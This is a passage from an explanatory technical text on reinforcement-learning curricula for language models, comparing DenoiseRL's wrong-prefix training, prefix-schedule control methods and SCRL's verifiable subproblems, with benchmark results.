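For agents, *SERO* (2026) uses a similar check. It trains an agent on an expert's actions but gives less weight to those that follow an action the agent was unlikely to take. If the agent's scores for the expert's first three actions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the fourth gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. In a deterministic environment with a fixed list of actions, this product is the probability that the agent would repeat the expert's first three actions.

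A trainer could calculate the same product for every starting point in a recording. A low value suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because the agent may reach an equivalent state by another route. A few full attempts from the true beginning would show whether there is a problem.

### Prefixes that contain mistakes

A feedback schedule reveals more of the solution when the model fails. If that solution is flawed, the longer prefix can make the next attempt harder instead of easier. Comparing the model's success rate with and without the prefix shows whether this is happening, at least on problems that the model can sometimes solve unaided.

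Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, use wrong prefixes on purpose, to train a model to recover from mistakes. Their procedure for mathematics is as follows:

1. A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters writes eight answers to each of 7,500 problems. The program keeps the problems on which it gave a wrong answer.
2. The stronger model receives the first part of a wrong answer and makes 16 attempts to continue to the right one. It learns only from the text it writes itself.
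3. If it succeeds more than 75% of the time, the program reveals more of the wrong answer next time, up to half of it. If it succeeds less often, the program reveals less.

The prefixes start at zero length and grow as the model improves, the opposite of a reverse curriculum. In one example, a school has between 150 and 200 pupils, and when one is absent, the rest divide equally into six groups. The task is to add up all the possible numbers of pupils. The wrong prefix treats 103 as between 150 and 200 and ends with 392. The trained model goes back to the limits of 150 and 200, finds all nine possible numbers and correctly adds them up to 1,575.

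Xu and colleagues also tested correct prefixes from the same weak model. These were the average scores on five reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| GRPO with correct prefixes from the weak model | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| GRPO with wrong prefixes (DenoiseRL) | 42.2% | 44.9% |

Correct prefixes made the results worse than no prefixes, probably because a stronger model needs no help on problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve, so the prefixes only made easy problems easier. This suggests that prefixes can hurt when the model doesn't need them, but it is little evidence about prefixes for problems that the model always fails.

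Part of DenoiseRL's gain may not depend on realistic mistakes. When the prefixes were random tokens, the smaller model averaged 40.5% and kept about a third of the improvement over GRPO. During DenoiseRL training, the model's answers were also 1.9 times as long as with GRPO, and each step took 1.4 times as long, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

The gain was larger for an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. In unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 88.1% of the time after training with DenoiseRL and 79.9% after GRPO. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that bad starts on easy problems sped up training more than head starts on hard ones. DenoiseRL may therefore help when a model's training problems have become too easy. It doesn't help on problems the model always fails, since a bad start can only make them harder.

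### Too many problems for separate schedules

Suppose a trainer has 100,000 problems and uses 64 per step for 1,000 steps. With only 64,000 visits, many problems never come up and few come up twice. A separate schedule for each problem has almost no results to work from, which is why AdaBack falls back on averages. Amani and colleagues suggest using the ratio from the most similar problems instead, but have not tested it.

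Beliaev's shared ratio is one fix. Wang and colleagues use another, in which the program uses its results on all the problems to learn a single rule for choosing prefixes. The rule sets the share of a solution's total surprisal that should remain, which makes short and long solutions comparable. The program also scales the results so that long or unfamiliar solutions don't dominate the average.

DenoiseRL changes the order of practice by keeping an active set of only 16 problems and training on all of them at every step. Once a problem's prefix ratio has settled, a new problem replaces it and starts from the average ratio of the set. The model therefore practices each problem several times in a row, while earlier results on that problem are still relevant.

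Xu and colleagues compared this with simpler kinds of control. Separate ratios raised the four-billion-parameter model's average score by 15.6 points over the untrained model, a shared ratio by 13.9 and a fixed ratio by 13.5. After the first 500 steps, the average success rate was within five points of its target 97% of the time with separate ratios, but only 12% of the time with the shared one. Beliaev's shared ratio stayed much closer to its target, so the poor tracking may come from Xu and colleagues' version. A small active set slows the model's progress through the whole collection.

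### No known solution

A reverse curriculum needs at least one state from which success is possible and closer than it is from the original start. For a written problem, that means part of a correct solution. The trainer could instead start the model partway through its own failed attempts, but wouldn't know which parts of them were correct. If the model failed from every starting point, the trainer couldn't tell whether the text it started from already contained a mistake or the model just couldn't finish.

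*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, SCRL, for problems whose solutions the model can't use as a prefix. A language model turns the solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, the last being the original problem. For the mug problem, these could be how many mugs the shop bought, how many it could sell, how much it took in sales and how much profit it made.

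The learner sees all four questions and answers them in order in a single attempt. The verifier checks each answer, but credit stops at the first mistake, so scores of 1, 1, 0, 1 become 1, 1, 0, 0. The program compares each answer only with answers to the same question from other attempts. An attempt that gets the first two right can therefore earn credit for them even if no attempt solves the whole problem. Half of each group's attempts begin from the original problem alone, to prepare the model for the test.

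Jiang and colleagues trained three models on 1,024 hard problems and report these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% |
| QuestA | 16.0% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| SCRL | 16.4% | 35.0% | 38.3% |

QuestA is a simple reverse curriculum that reveals the first half of each solution for 150 training steps, then the first quarter for the next 150. In this comparison it never trained with none of the solution revealed, so SCRL's lead over it doesn't show how SCRL would compare with a schedule that ends that way.

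Most of the gain seems to come from the questions and little from the separate credit for each answer. On five benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% with GRPO and 44.2% with SCRL. The model scored 43.9% when it still saw all four questions but the verifier checked only the last answer. Giving separate credit without stopping at the first mistake lowered the score to 41.9%.

The questions can also reveal part of the solution. In one example, the problem is to count the ways a ball can bounce 2,009 times inside a triangle before it returns to a corner. The first question asks for a formula for the number of bounces, but the second includes the resulting equation. A badly worded question can instead block credit for everything after it.

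SCRL also can't start on an unsolved problem, because the language model that writes its questions is given the full solution. That model doesn't need to be strong. SCRL still scored 43.0% when a four-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.
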